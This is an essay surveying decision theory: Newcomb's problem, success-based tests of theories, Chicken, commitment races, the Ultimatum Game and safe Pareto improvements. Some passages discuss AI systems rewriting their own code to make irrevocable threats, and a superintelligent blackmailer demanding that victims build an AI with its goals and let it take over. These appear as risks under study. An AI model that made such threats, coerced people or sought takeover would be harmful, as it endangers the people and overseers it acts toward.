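Some philosophers would settle the dispute by asking which procedure leaves agents better off. They see a decision procedure as a tool for getting what an agent wants, and they care whether it endorses itself only if self-endorsement serves that purpose. In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) defends this view by comparing decision theorists to pharmaceutical researchers, who judge a drug by what it does for patients.

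Schelling thought about games in much the same way. Suppose two people in separate rooms each say "heads" or "tails", and both win a prize if they match. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer matching on heads to matching on tails, so players who follow it pick at random and win half the time. In practice, most people say "heads" and do much better. Schelling concluded that the best rule the players can find is rational, however they found it.

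Greene runs his experiments on paper, deducing from a problem's description how different agents would do on average. He thinks one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about what to vary in Newcomb's problem and what to hold fixed. If we vary the act and hold the prediction fixed, taking both boxes always earns $1,000 more. If we vary the decision theory and let the predictor study each kind of agent, those whose theory recommends one box earn far more. The same is true when the boxes are transparent.

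This test can give different advice from evidential decision theory (EDT). In the smoking lesion case, neither the agent's act nor her theory affects the lesion, so both experiments favor smoking.

Greene varies the theory because false beliefs, limited abilities and bad luck can all keep an agent from her goals, and he thinks it would be odd if her rationality did so too. He therefore assumes that agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited time to calculate, and asks which of them do best. Rachel would not be persuaded, because she thinks that her rationality got her the extra $1,000 and that the predictor's opinion of her held her back.

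Even theories designed to help agents do well can do badly in some cases. David Gauthier proposed in 1986 that a disposition to choose in a certain way is rational if no other disposition would give the agent more expected utility. He later narrowed this, so that an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never made it. Greene points out that the narrower rule still does well with promises but badly with threats. McClennen's resolute chooser keeps to plans she has actually made, so in Newcomb's problem she takes both boxes if she first hears of them after the prediction.

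Meacham's rule avoids that problem by using the agent's initial probabilities, but Greene finds a different problem in its causal version. If the predictor made the forecast at noon on July 1, 2017, committing to one box would have helped only before then. The rule therefore depends on how likely the agent would have thought it, with no evidence at all, that the current time was before that moment. Greene doubts anyone could specify that probability.

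Greene's own test is also limited, because it begins only when an agent can adopt a decision theory. If the predictor made her prediction before the agent was born, no theory the agent adopts can affect it, and Greene says that we would then be testing whatever produced the agent. Updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends taking one box even then, so its supporters can't rely on Greene's test in every case.

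Yudkowsky also puts winning first. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, he recognizes that it is easy to argue for one-boxing in words and much harder to find coherent mathematics that recommends it without absurd results elsewhere. He was convinced that a rational agent should come away with the million before he had the mathematics, and he went looking for a theory to fit that conviction.

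### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Lewis took the title of his paper from a taunt that one-boxers aimed at two-boxers, "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Everyone can foresee that one-boxers will make more money on average, so causal decision theory (CDT) seems to recommend an option that its followers know does worse.

Lewis replied that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He quoted Gibbard and Harper's conclusion that irrational agents can end up richer if a good predictor chooses to reward irrationality. Lewis preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" it, since the money is in the box before the agent chooses.

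This reply can suggest that the predictor is biased against rational people. Greene objects that she rewards people based on how many boxes she expects them to take, whether or not their choice is rational. He thinks causal theorists should accept that rational agents sometimes end up poorer, and he reads Lewis, Gibbard and Harper as saying only that.

Lewis also wanted to know whether one-boxers had to accept the moral. If they did, it should be possible to describe a predictor who openly rewards whichever choice EDT condemns. Suppose she announces that this is her policy, and the agent believes her and trusts her predictions. Write *M* for the million being in the box. Since $1,000 is 0.001 of a million, EDT condemns taking one box if

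P(M | one box) < P(M | two boxes) + 0.001

But if EDT rules out taking one box, the predictor rewards it, so the probability on the left is close to 1 and the one on the right is close to 0, which contradicts the inequality. If EDT rules out taking two boxes, the predictor rewards that instead, and the same contradiction arises in reverse. If the two choices are tied, EDT rules out neither, so the predictor leaves no million. Taking both boxes is then better by $1,000, so the choices aren't tied.

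No predictor can openly reward a choice that is irrational under EDT, because promising a large enough reward makes that choice rational under EDT. Lewis reluctantly called the dispute a standoff, in which two-boxers can consistently say that ending up poorer proves nothing and one-boxers can consistently disagree.

### A two-boxer changes his mind

Wolfgang Spohn was a committed two-boxer from 1976 and accepted Lewis's answer for many years. In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, he writes that the answer had come to sound "self-pitying". He kept causal decision theory, but he argues that it recommends taking one box once the agent counts her own decision among the causes at work.

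He introduces the idea with the philosopher Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin will make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner will check your intention, and you keep the money whether or not you drink. By noon you will have no reason to drink, and if you foresee this, it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to.

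Spohn's answer is that the agent should decide before midnight to drink, and that deciding includes refusing to reconsider. The decision then causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. A causal agent who weighs these effects will accept a few hours of illness for $10,000. Spohn suggests that in Newcomb's problem, the agent's state of mind likewise causes both the prediction and her choice of boxes.

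A variation on the smoking case shows how this differs from EDT. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, Spohn would smoke. But if the desire itself caused cancer, independently of smoking, an agent would do better not to have the desire, and so not to smoke.

Spohn's account is less convincing when the agent first hears about the boxes after the prediction. He suggests that she may have been committed to one box all along, just by being rational, and that she discovers this by deliberating. Similarly, people have a settled view about whether polar bears live in Africa even if they have never considered the question. Spohn concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. A causal theorist could agree that the commitment was worth having and still ask what an agent should do if she deliberates and finds that she never had it.

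### Cases where evidential agents are poorer

In 2008, Arntzenius tried to turn the taunt against those who use it. In his example, Mary has to bet on every game in a long series between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and the Yankees win 90% of the time.

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Mary bets on the Yankees | $1 | −$2 |
| Mary bets on the Red Sox | −$1 | $2 |

Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells Mary whether she is going to win it. If she is going to win, the Red Sox pay her $2 and the Yankees only $1. If she is going to lose, the Red Sox cost her $1 and the Yankees $2. Under EDT she bets on the Red Sox every time, and her average result is

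0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70

Arntzenius's causal agent relies on the 90% figure whatever the predictor tells her, so she always bets on the Yankees and makes an average of $0.70.

Ahmed and the philosopher Huw Price replied in 2012, objecting among other things that Arntzenius had averaged over the wrong set of bets. Among the bets Mary knows she will win, backing the Red Sox pays more, and among those she knows she will lose, it costs less. She does badly overall because she gets bad news before nine bets out of ten. A two-boxer who finds the million missing could make a similar excuse.

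An evidential agent who doesn't update on what the predictor tells her doesn't need the excuse. Before she hears from the predictor, she can see that always betting on the Yankees earns $0.70 a game on average, while always betting on the Red Sox loses $0.70.

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, also considers Arntzenius's argument unsound, but he thinks there is a better one. He first explains what is wrong with the original taunt, using a game called Bluecomb. An observer puts a million in the opaque box for people with blue eyes and leaves it empty for everyone else. If blue-eyed people happen to take one box and others take two, the one-boxers will be much richer, but because of their eyes and not their choices. Wells thinks the predictor in Newcomb's problem likewise gives some people better opportunities than others, perhaps because a scan shows a feature that one-boxers'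 brains tend to have. A comparison of wealth is evidence about rationality only if everyone had the same opportunities.

His own case, Newcomb Coin Toss, is meant to meet this condition. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a check for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. After the coin toss, a reliable predictor predicts whether she will take the box for free or buy it, and he sets a light. If the box contains the check and he expects her to take it for free, he turns the light on. If it contains the bill and he expects her to buy it, he turns the light off. In the other two cases, he tosses another coin to decide. The agent can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without seeing it.

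If the predictor is never wrong, EDT gives these values once she has looked:

| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the box for $3,000 | $3,000 | −$3,667 |
| Take the box for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 |

She would therefore buy the box whichever way the light was set. She knows beforehand that buying loses $2,000 on average and that taking the box for free makes $1,000. So she pays $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A causal agent with the same chances on the first coin looks at the light, takes the box for free anyway, and makes $1,000.

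Defenders of EDT might say that the evidential agent only needed a way to bind herself. Wells answers that the causal agent can't bind herself either and still does better, and he rejects EDT. But an evidential agent who doesn't update also looks at the light and takes the box for free, because that plan has the highest value before she looks. The argument is strong against EDT in its usual form, but it doesn't affect the version without updating.

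In Newcomb Coin Toss, EDT loses and also fails to endorse itself. Wells notes that EDT would recommend that the agent arrange to follow CDT in this case if she could. The usual explanations for such a conflict don't apply, because her values don't change and she doesn't forget anything.

One-boxers can still question Wells's comparison with eye color. A blue-eyed player who started taking both boxes would still find the million, but a one-boxer whose way of choosing changed before the next prediction would not. One-boxers conclude that they earned their opportunities by how they choose. To Wells, what the predictor saw in a player's brain yesterday is as far beyond her control today as the color of her eyes. Bales (2018) concludes in *Richness and rationality* that the original taunt leads to deadlock, much as Lewis had thought.

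### Four measures of winning

The two sides use different measures of success, and at least four are in play:

| Measure | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, million visible | View it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff compared with the alternatives open at the time | Two boxes, by $1,000 | Two boxes, by $1,000 | CDT |
| Expected payoff of each act, given present evidence | One box, $990,000 to $11,000 | Two boxes, by $1,000 | EDT |
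| Expected payoff of the policy, from the prior | One box, $990,000 to $11,000 | One box, $990,010 to $11,000 | UDT, functional decision theory (FDT) and EDT without updating |
| Average payoff against a given population | Depends on the predictors | Depends on the predictors | None in general |

Gallow shows how the disagreement between CDT and EDT survives even if both sides look at long-run averages. Let *K* stand for the possible states of the boxes. His two-boxer calculates what act *A* would have earned in the circumstances that someone who chooses *B* can expect:

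R(A | B) = Σ P(K | B) · V(A and K)

A one-boxer compares R(one | one), which is $990,000, with R(two | two), which is $11,000. A two-boxer equalizes opportunities by comparing R(two | two) with R(one | two), which is $10,000, and finds that two-boxing yields $1,000 more.

A drawback of comparing an act with its alternatives is that this can rule out every option. In another of Gallow's games, a predictor who is right 80% of the time puts $100 behind the door, black or white, that he expects the player not to choose. If she chooses black, she can expect to make $20, but could have expected $80 from white. The reverse is true if she chooses white. So either choice looks irrational once she has made it.

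*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) describes a similar game in which a causal agent can lose money. A predictor puts a $1 charge in the box he expects her to choose and $3 in the other. If she thinks the charge is in box A with probability *p*, CDT values box A at $3 − $4*p* and box B at $4*p* − $1. At least one of these values is always $1 or more, so she plays, and she loses $1 whenever the predictor is right. If she instead treated her later choice of box as something to predict, she would expect to lose and decline to play.

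Measuring a policy from the prior avoids the problem, because the agent considers the predictor's response when she compares policies. But it relies on her prior being reasonable. Suppose every predictor she met were contrary, filling box B only for people he expected to take both boxes. With the usual 99% accuracy, two-boxers would average $991,000 and one-boxers $10,000. An agent who had thought such predictors very unlikely might have chosen one-boxing because it was the best policy by her prior, and would then average only $10,000.

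The agent's average payoff against a population of opponents would reveal her mistake, but she can't use it unless she knows whom she will meet. Greene avoids this problem by assuming that the agent's beliefs are accurate. If her prior matches the true frequencies of opponents, a policy's expected and average payoffs will agree over a long enough run.

Caspar Oesterheld, quoted in the forum post *If we can find a problem where EDT clearly and irrevocably gives the wrong answer*, thinks that settling on a measure of performance is probably as hard as settling on a decision theory. Most plausible measures correspond to a theory that maximizes them. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* goes further and denies that there is any fact about which theory is better. It compares the dispute to an argument about which programming language is best.

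Even so, an agent can do badly by her own measure. Before she looks at the light, the evidential agent in Newcomb Coin Toss agrees that the causal agent has the better plan. A causal agent who learns about Newcomb's problem before the prediction agrees that one-boxers will do better. Both agents can be criticized by their own measure of success, so a supporter of the success test has a reason to care about reflective consistency.

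### Opponents who pay by procedure

No decision procedure does best against every possible opponent. For any procedure *P* and any other procedure *Q*, we can describe an opponent who finds out which procedure each agent uses, gives $1 million to everyone who uses *Q*, and gives nothing to anyone else. Users of *Q* will do better against this opponent than users of *P*, even if the two procedures always lead to the same choices.

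Nobody needs to think highly of *Q*. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* describes an imaginary demon who scans people's brains and tortures anyone who is more than minimally rational. It would be good to be irrational if he were around, but we can't learn anything from this about how to reason.

Greene excludes cases where the payoffs depend on which theory the agent uses. He compares them to a drug trial in which someone poisons every patient who receives the real treatment. Patients given the placebo would do better, but nobody would prescribe it for that reason. Even among the remaining problems, he suspects that no single theory always does best.

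An opponent may read an agent's reasoning only to predict what she will do, as Newcomb's predictor might. We can test for this by replacing her with an agent who reasons differently but would make the same choice in every situation. If the payoffs stay the same, the problem is fair.

In practice, an opponent may use an agent's decision procedure as a clue to what the agent would do. Suppose a lender reads that a borrower uses CDT and turns her down because he expects her to default. If she would default, he is responding to what she would do. But she may have added an exception for loans, which he failed to notice. She would then be as willing to repay as another borrower, but only the other borrower would get a loan. The problem is then unfair by the definition, even though the lender has no grudge against CDT. She would have a reason to want a procedure that he could recognize more easily,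 even if it never changed what she did.

Reflective consistency and winning don't always coincide, even on fair problems. CDT's reflectively consistent successor earns far less than a one-boxer from a predictor who studied the agent before it rewrote itself. This problem is fair because the predictor cares only about how many boxes the agent will take.

Omega and No-mega are another example. They reward opposite policies, and both respond only to what the agent would do. If an agent using UDT overestimates her chance of meeting Omega, she may be reflectively consistent and still earn less than someone who would refuse to pay Omega.

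Reflective consistency and winning coincide if winning means having the policy with the highest expected payoff, calculated from the agent's own prior. In fair problems, UDT 1.1 gives an agent both. This is an advantage over CDT and ordinary EDT, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will earn more than the people around her.

### Whether winning is enough

In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) consider several things people might mean by good performance, and argue that appeals to it give little guidance about what to believe or how to decide.

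One standard is that an agent should avoid any series of choices that is certain to leave her worse off than another series would. Almost everyone accepts it, but it permits a great deal. An agent can meet it if her behavior fits some prior and some set of preferences, even if that prior has nothing to do with what she believes.

Another is to use methods whose results approach the best possible as the agent gains experience. The mathematical guarantees for such methods assume that the agent can keep trying, can recover from mistakes, and can observe how well she is doing by the standard she cares about. Clifton and DiGiovanni are mainly concerned with the long-term future, where none of these assumptions holds.

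A method's past success is only useful if whatever made it work then will make it work now. Someone who trusts her intuition about people may have no reason to trust it about the stock market. To judge whether the same causes still operate, she needs other beliefs, and she can't justify all of those by past success without circular reasoning. Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that she must also rely on principles, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses, that she accepts for other reasons.

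They also object to rejecting a decision theory because it gives a counterintuitive answer. If "winning" just means giving the answer we already favored, it isn't an independent test. Both sides in Bomb rely on a prior view about which perspective matters, whether they think it absurd to burn to death to save $100 or absurd to pay $100 to avoid a negligible risk.

Readers of *Winning isn't enough* questioned whether anyone held the views it attacks. One knew of nobody who thought avoiding certain losses was a complete guide to action, and complained that the essay named few opponents. The reply was that arguments from certain loss are common in the literature, and that people often ask which theory performs best without saying what they mean. The second point seems to describe the original taunt fairly, but not Greene, who specifies his experiments in some detail.

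Another reader argued that looking at who wins is the right way to see what is wrong with taking both boxes. An agent's way of choosing can determine which situations she ends up in, but an ordinary payoff table treats every situation as equally real. This is a clear statement of the case for UDT. But Rachel could agree that how she chooses can determine which situations she ends up in and still take both boxes.

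A third exchange concerned an agent who holds a range of probabilities and makes a new plan at every step, choosing among the plans her current probabilities permit. A reader asked whether she would automatically avoid a series of choices sure to leave her worse off, and the answer was that in general she would not. She would also have to rule out plans that looked bad from an earlier point of view, so even this minimal kind of winning requires her to stay consistent with a prior.

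## Threats and races to commit

An agent who sticks to the policy that looked best under her prior may meet an opponent doing the same. In the game of Chicken, this can leave both much worse off.

### One game of Chicken

Two drivers speed toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The payoffs, with the row driver's first, are:

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
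| Go straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each driver would most like to go straight while the other swerves. But swerving is the best response to someone who is certain to go straight, because a payoff of 1 is better than 0. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other driver will therefore beat anyone who makes the best response.

Suppose Anna will play against a series of strangers. Assume that she can't throw out her own wheel, and that two drivers who still have their wheels will both swerve. She only has to decide what to do if the other driver throws out his. Her policy can be to yield, which means swerving, or to resist, which means going straight.

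Some of the strangers are watchful. A watchful driver can tell what Anna's policy is, and throws out his wheel only if she would yield. The rest are stubborn, and throw out their wheels regardless. If Anna's policy is to yield, everyone throws out his wheel and she always gets 1. If her policy is to resist, she gets 3 from watchful drivers, who keep their wheels, and 0 from stubborn ones, who crash into her. If a fraction *s* of the drivers are stubborn, resisting is better when

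3(1 − s) > 1

which means when *s* is below two thirds.

| Share of stubborn drivers | Policy of yielding | Policy of resisting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 1 | 0.6 |

Suppose Anna thinks one driver in ten is stubborn. If she uses updateless decision theory (UDT), she will resist, going straight even if the other driver throws out his steering wheel. One day the other driver does this. A watchful driver wouldn't have done that to her, so this one must be stubborn. Anna will get 0 if she keeps to the policy she endorsed and goes straight, and 1 if she swerves. Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) both recommend swerving, although an agent who followed either would have been glad to bind herself to resist before any watchful driver studied her.

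A driver who sees that her opponent has thrown out his steering wheel is in much the same position as someone whom Omega asks for money after the coin has landed heads. The difference is that the coin's result doesn't depend on how people are expected to respond, whereas the other driver may have thrown out his wheel because he thought most people would yield.

Parfit describes a deadlier case in *Reasons and Persons*. If I say that I will do something unless you do as I ask, he calls it a warning if my doing it would be worse only for you, and a threat if it would be worse for both of us. In his example, two men share a desert island, and each can see how the other is disposed to act. One turns himself into someone who always carries out his threats, and makes the other his slave by threatening to destroy the island with a bomb. The slave can free himself by becoming someone who always ignores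 threats, because a master who sees this has no reason to threaten him.

Then the master has a moment of forgetfulness and threatens to set off the bomb unless he gets a coconut. The other man ignores him, and they both die. Parfit thinks it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to ignore this threat. He took the same view of the robbery, where he thought it rational to take the drug but irrational to do what it made him do. He would presumably say that Anna was right to acquire her policy but wrong to crash.

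Under Gauthier's narrower rule of 1994, an agent carries out a plan only if she is better off for having made it, so the rule treats promises and threats differently. The second player in McClennen's game would keep an assurance that he will hold back, because the assurance gets him a payoff of 3 instead of 2. But an agent who follows the rule will drop a failed threat, since carrying it out would only add to her loss.

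The rule applies to Anna too, since her policy of resisting is a threat by Parfit's definition. Crashing gives her 0, and without the policy she would have had 1, so under Gauthier's rule she should swerve. Watchful drivers can foresee this and will throw out their steering wheels, so she would average 1 a game instead of 2.7. Agents who follow the rule therefore can't deter a threat if resisting it would leave them worse off than giving in.

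### Racing to commit

Now suppose Anna can throw out her own wheel. A driver who sees her do it and makes the best response will swerve, so Anna will get 4 instead of 3. Every other driver can do the same. If two drivers facing each other both throw out their wheels before either sees the other do it, they crash.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes a race to commit among agents he calls consequentialists. He uses the word narrowly, for agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care whether somebody's past malicious behavior produced the options they now face. They will threaten anyone who won't retaliate and might give in. They will also give in to credible threats unless they are worried enough about their reputations. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do.

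Which agent commits "first" depends on what each has learned about the other when it commits, not on the time on the clock. Suppose someone switches on a bargaining program on Monday, and it spends the week studying a rival program whose owner has published the code but won't run it until Friday. By Thursday the program has worked out that the rival will demand $9 out of any $10 and never accept less, so it settles for $1, and the rival has won the race without having been switched on.

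An agent can therefore gain by committing before it has thought much, because it can't give in to a demand it hasn't discovered. The agents might all do better if they waited and learned more about each other, but each has a reason to commit early. Adopting UDT doesn't remove this pressure. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, based on whatever the agent believes at the time. The agent will bully those it expects to give in, and give in to those it believes have already committed. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he couldn't bind himself.

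Two agents can end up in conflict even if neither tries to exploit the other. *The Commitment Races problem* gives an example with two AI systems, based on two standard ideas of a fair bargain. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions can differ a lot. Suppose two agents have to share 100 liters of water. The first can use any amount, but the second has room for only 50, and each values every liter it can use equally. Under the Nash solution they get 50 liters each, because no other split gives a larger product of their shares. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the first gets 66⅔ liters and the second 33⅓, because each then gets the same fraction, two thirds, of the most it could use.

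Suppose the first agent thinks the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is fair and the second thinks the Nash solution is. Long before they meet, each rewrites itself to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share. When they meet, their demands add up to 116⅔ liters. Each thinks the other is demanding too much, so they fight, although even a bad compromise would have been better for both.

Kokotajlo argues that the pressure to commit early could make even intelligent agents act before they are wise enough to see the danger. He also considers the objection that damaging fights are fairly rare among people. He thinks that AI systems may find it easier to make irrevocable threats, because they could alter their own code, and to convince others that they will carry them out. Some may also be harder to retaliate against.

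A commenter on his post suggested that a driver could defend herself with a blindfold. If the other driver knows she can't see whether he has thrown out his steering wheel, he gains nothing by doing so. But refusing to look is a commitment to act on what she already believes, and if each driver expects the other to be watching, they can still crash. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), relied on a similar defense, in which an agent refuses to simulate the other until it has committed. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might keep a small overlap between two commitments from growing into a disaster.

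### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents who behave foolishly when someone appears to be committed. He finds it especially suspicious that an agent with less computing power should win by thinking less. He would respond so that the other side gains nothing from an unfair demand, no matter when they made it.

He illustrates this with the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or refuses. If she refuses, neither gets anything. A causal agent accepts any positive amount, so a proposer who knows this will keep nearly everything. The responder could remove his incentive to make low offers by refusing anything below $5, but she would then get nothing from a proposer who offered $4 because he honestly believed he deserved $6.

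Yudkowsky would accept such an offer some of the time. Suppose the proposer wants to keep $6 and the responder thinks that $5 is fair. If she accepts with probability *p*, he can expect 6*p*. This is less than the $5 he could have had by making a fair offer if

p < 5/6

So she accepts with probability just under 5/6, which gives her about $3.33 on average, while refusing outright would give her nothing. In general, if he tries to keep *k* dollars and she thinks his fair share is *f*, she accepts with probability slightly below *f*/*k*.

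| Proposer tries to keep | Chance of acceptance, just under | Responder expects about | Average share of the $10 lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 5/6 | $3.33 | 17% |
| $7 | 5/7 | $2.14 | 29% |
| $8 | 5/8 | $1.25 | 38% |
| $9 | 5/9 | $0.56 | 44% |

Yudkowsky thinks an agent should refuse an unfair demand only often enough to make it unprofitable. The refusals aren't a punishment, and he opposes hurting people to get back at them for a threat. In a work of fiction where he explains the rule, children split 12 pieces of candy and roll a die to decide whether to accept an unfair offer. Nobody gets angry, because everyone knows the child who refused was only following the rule.

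The same method improves Anna's policy in Chicken. When a driver throws out his wheel, she can swerve with a probability just under 3/4. He can then expect slightly less than 4 × 3/4 = 3, which is what he would have had by keeping his wheel. Watchful drivers therefore still keep their wheels, and she gets about 0.75 from stubborn drivers instead of 0. Her policy is worth about

3(1 − s) + 0.75s = 3 − 2.25s

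which is better than yielding unless more than 8/9 of drivers are stubborn. And when she does meet a stubborn driver, keeping to her policy costs her only about 0.25 compared with yielding.

A driver can resist less often if a crash is worse for her opponent. Suppose a crash is worth −100 to each driver, going straight while the other swerves is worth 5, and a fair outcome is worth 2. She can then swerve about 97% of the time, and an opponent who throws out his steering wheel will still get less than 2 on average.

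This is a big improvement on refusing every time, but it works best against people who know they are facing it. Suppose a driver named Boris can't tell who would yield. If he throws out his wheel, he gets 4 from people who yield and nothing from people who always resist. If he keeps it, he gets 3 from everyone. So he should throw it out if he thinks more than three quarters of drivers would yield. But if the rest swerve just under three quarters of the time instead of always resisting, he loses almost nothing against them by throwing it out, and even a small chance of meeting someone who yields makes it worthwhile. If he thinks 20% of drivers would yield, the other 80% must swerve no more than 11/16 of the time to deter him. Swerving more often does less damage in each encounter, but deters fewer of the people who commit without knowing whom they will meet.

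DiGiovanni makes a similar objection. An opponent may have committed to a threat earlier, expecting a different response, even if it may be foolish to threaten someone you know will respond as Yudkowsky recommends. Suppose Boris believes that 80% of drivers would yield. He expects 3.2 from throwing out his wheel and 3 from keeping it, so he throws it out. Anna, who thinks that 10% of drivers are stubborn, has a policy of always resisting. They crash, and both get 0. Each chose the better of two policies by their own prior, and neither was irrational by UDT's standard. At least one of them may have had a mistaken prior, but checking that they endorsed their own procedures would not have revealed it.

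Supporters of Yudkowsky's rule would apply it even to an opponent who, like a stone with a demand carved into it, can't be deterred. They would do so although refusing such an opponent seems wasteful, because if an agent made an exception, other people would have a reason to make themselves impossible to deter before they met her. She could limit the exception to those who would have been impossible to deter anyway, but she would then have to work out who they were.

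The players in the Ultimatum Game can also disagree about what is fair, since each takes their own idea of a fair split as given. If the proposer sincerely thinks he deserves $6 and the responder sincerely thinks he deserves $5, they will lose an average of a sixth of the money per game. One of them could change their mind after enough refusals. But if she is known to revise her idea of fairness when negotiations fail, he has a reason to make them fail. He could also adopt a policy of penalizing people whose idea of fairness differs from his, and then each player would have an incentive to be fair by the other's standard.

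Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent agents to avoid this kind of escalation. He would refuse anyone who tried to win just by being one step more sophisticated than he was, and adding more steps would not change his answer. His critics agree that an agent *could* behave like this, but ask why most agents would, given that they may start with different beliefs and ideas of fairness.

### Doubts about a simple rule

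Dai is less confident than Yudkowsky that commitment races have a good solution, even in theory. He has thought about the problem on and off since 2009 and says he has made little progress. He understands what Yudkowsky would do in the Ultimatum Game, but doesn't know how to generalize it into a decision theory, even an informal one. He thinks everyone may just try to win these races as cleverly as they can, perhaps with some trading and cooperation. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural problem that he didn't know how to resolve. He had been describing properties that a solution ought to have.

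Kokotajlo goes further and suggests that there may be no simple algorithm in the family of CDT, EDT and UDT that does well among many different agents who can learn about each other and make commitments. Most people might do better than the best of these algorithms, so he would also consider more complicated agents. One of his examples maximizes expected utility but refuses any action that it classifies as letting itself be exploited. This agent will do badly if opponents can find exploitative offers that it fails to recognize, or if it rejects too many good offers.

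An agent that never gives in to threats can't be exploited, if exploitation means that the other side benefits, but an opponent that has already committed to carrying out a threat may still harm it. How much this matters depends on how many such opponents there are, as it did for Anna.

Kokotajlo also suggests that an agent could keep learning about the world but put off thinking in detail about what hostile agents might commit to, at least until it has a better theory of bargaining. This would reduce the danger of discovering a threat too soon. It would also avoid the rash commitments of an agent that stops thinking altogether.

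Kokotajlo is fairly optimistic that advanced AI systems will handle these conflicts better than people do. Dai points out that people set a low standard, since governments often negotiate with terrorists, and that an AI system that learned from people or deferred to them might be no better. Kokotajlo answers that most people would pay a ransom for someone they loved, yet kidnapping isn't a major problem, because governments suppress it. But Dai thinks a superintelligent blackmailer could do much more damage than a human one. It could demand that its victims build an AI system with its goals and let that system take over.

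### Commitments with a delay

Giving drivers time to change their minds might help prevent crashes that happen because they commit before seeing each other's commitments. The boomerang protocol does this by making every commitment provisional for a fixed period. Drivers register their commitments with a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, which records the time of each one. Before the period ends, each driver submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw his commitment. The system opens the decisions only after the deadline. A driver who committed later can make his decision depend on that of a driver who committed earlier, but not the reverse.

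Suppose the provisional period is one minute, and Anna and Boris have three minutes before they would collide.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:01 | Anna commits to going straight |
| 0:02 | Boris commits to going straight, before he has seen Anna's commitment |
| 0:53 | Boris submits a sealed decision to withdraw if Anna doesn't |
| 0:55 | Anna submits a sealed decision not to withdraw |
| After 1:02 | They reveal their decisions, and Boris swerves |

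In an ordinary game of Chicken, Anna and Boris would have been locked into a crash by 0:02. The protocol's other rules prevent new races. Neither driver can end the provisional period early, because if they could, both would hurry to do so. Anna could otherwise pressure Boris by revealing her decision before the deadline, so the protocol lets anyone who learns a sealed decision early cancel the commitment.

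Another rule lets the drivers bargain. In the original example, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 10, a driver who swerves loses 20, and each loses 100 in a crash. Boris offers to stop his car, admit that Anna is braver, and pay her 1 if she stops too. He then loses 1 instead of 20, and she gets 11 instead of 10. If she accepts, she can make her withdrawal conditional on his later decision to go through with the deal.

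All of this requires the drivers to use the system and to find it harder to bind themselves outside it. The protocol's designer thinks adoption would be the hardest part. Boris could also decide to go straight regardless, hoping that Anna would lose her nerve, perhaps to build a reputation for ruthlessness. Or a driver could announce a decision publicly and pay someone reliable to submit it under seal, which would defeat the secrecy.

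Even when the protocol works, agents still race to post first instead of racing to commit in ignorance. Whoever posts first still gets the better outcome. The protocol also can't help with a commitment that an agent built into itself before joining.

A simpler idea is for each side to withdraw its demand if it learns that the other has made an incompatible one. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, explains why this may fail. If Boris knows that Anna will withdraw whenever their demands conflict, he can safely demand more. Anna may foresee this and make an unconditional demand after all. DiGiovanni proposes to leave the demands unchanged and make the conflict itself less harmful.

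### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves everyone at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they would originally have used. The parties don't have to agree on what would have happened without the change or which deal is fair.

The idea grew out of surrogate goals. Caspar Oesterheld proposed these in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named them in a blog post the following year, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization in London. In 2022, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer gave the first formal account of safe Pareto improvements.

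Suppose a company uses a program to negotiate for it, and a criminal might threaten to burn down its warehouse. The company designs the program to weigh the deletion of a certain worthless file as heavily as the loss of the warehouse. The criminal can then threaten to delete the file instead, and the program is just as likely to pay. He prefers this threat if it is slightly easier to carry out than arson. If negotiations fail and he carries it out, the company loses only the file.

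*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) points out that a surrogate goal doesn't hurt the person making the threat, whereas a commitment never to give in would. The company also doesn't have to work out which side has the stronger bargaining position. But the criminal must believe the program cares about the file, and the program must respond the same way to both threats. If it becomes more willing to pay, he has a reason to ask for more, and if it becomes less willing, he will go back to threatening the warehouse.

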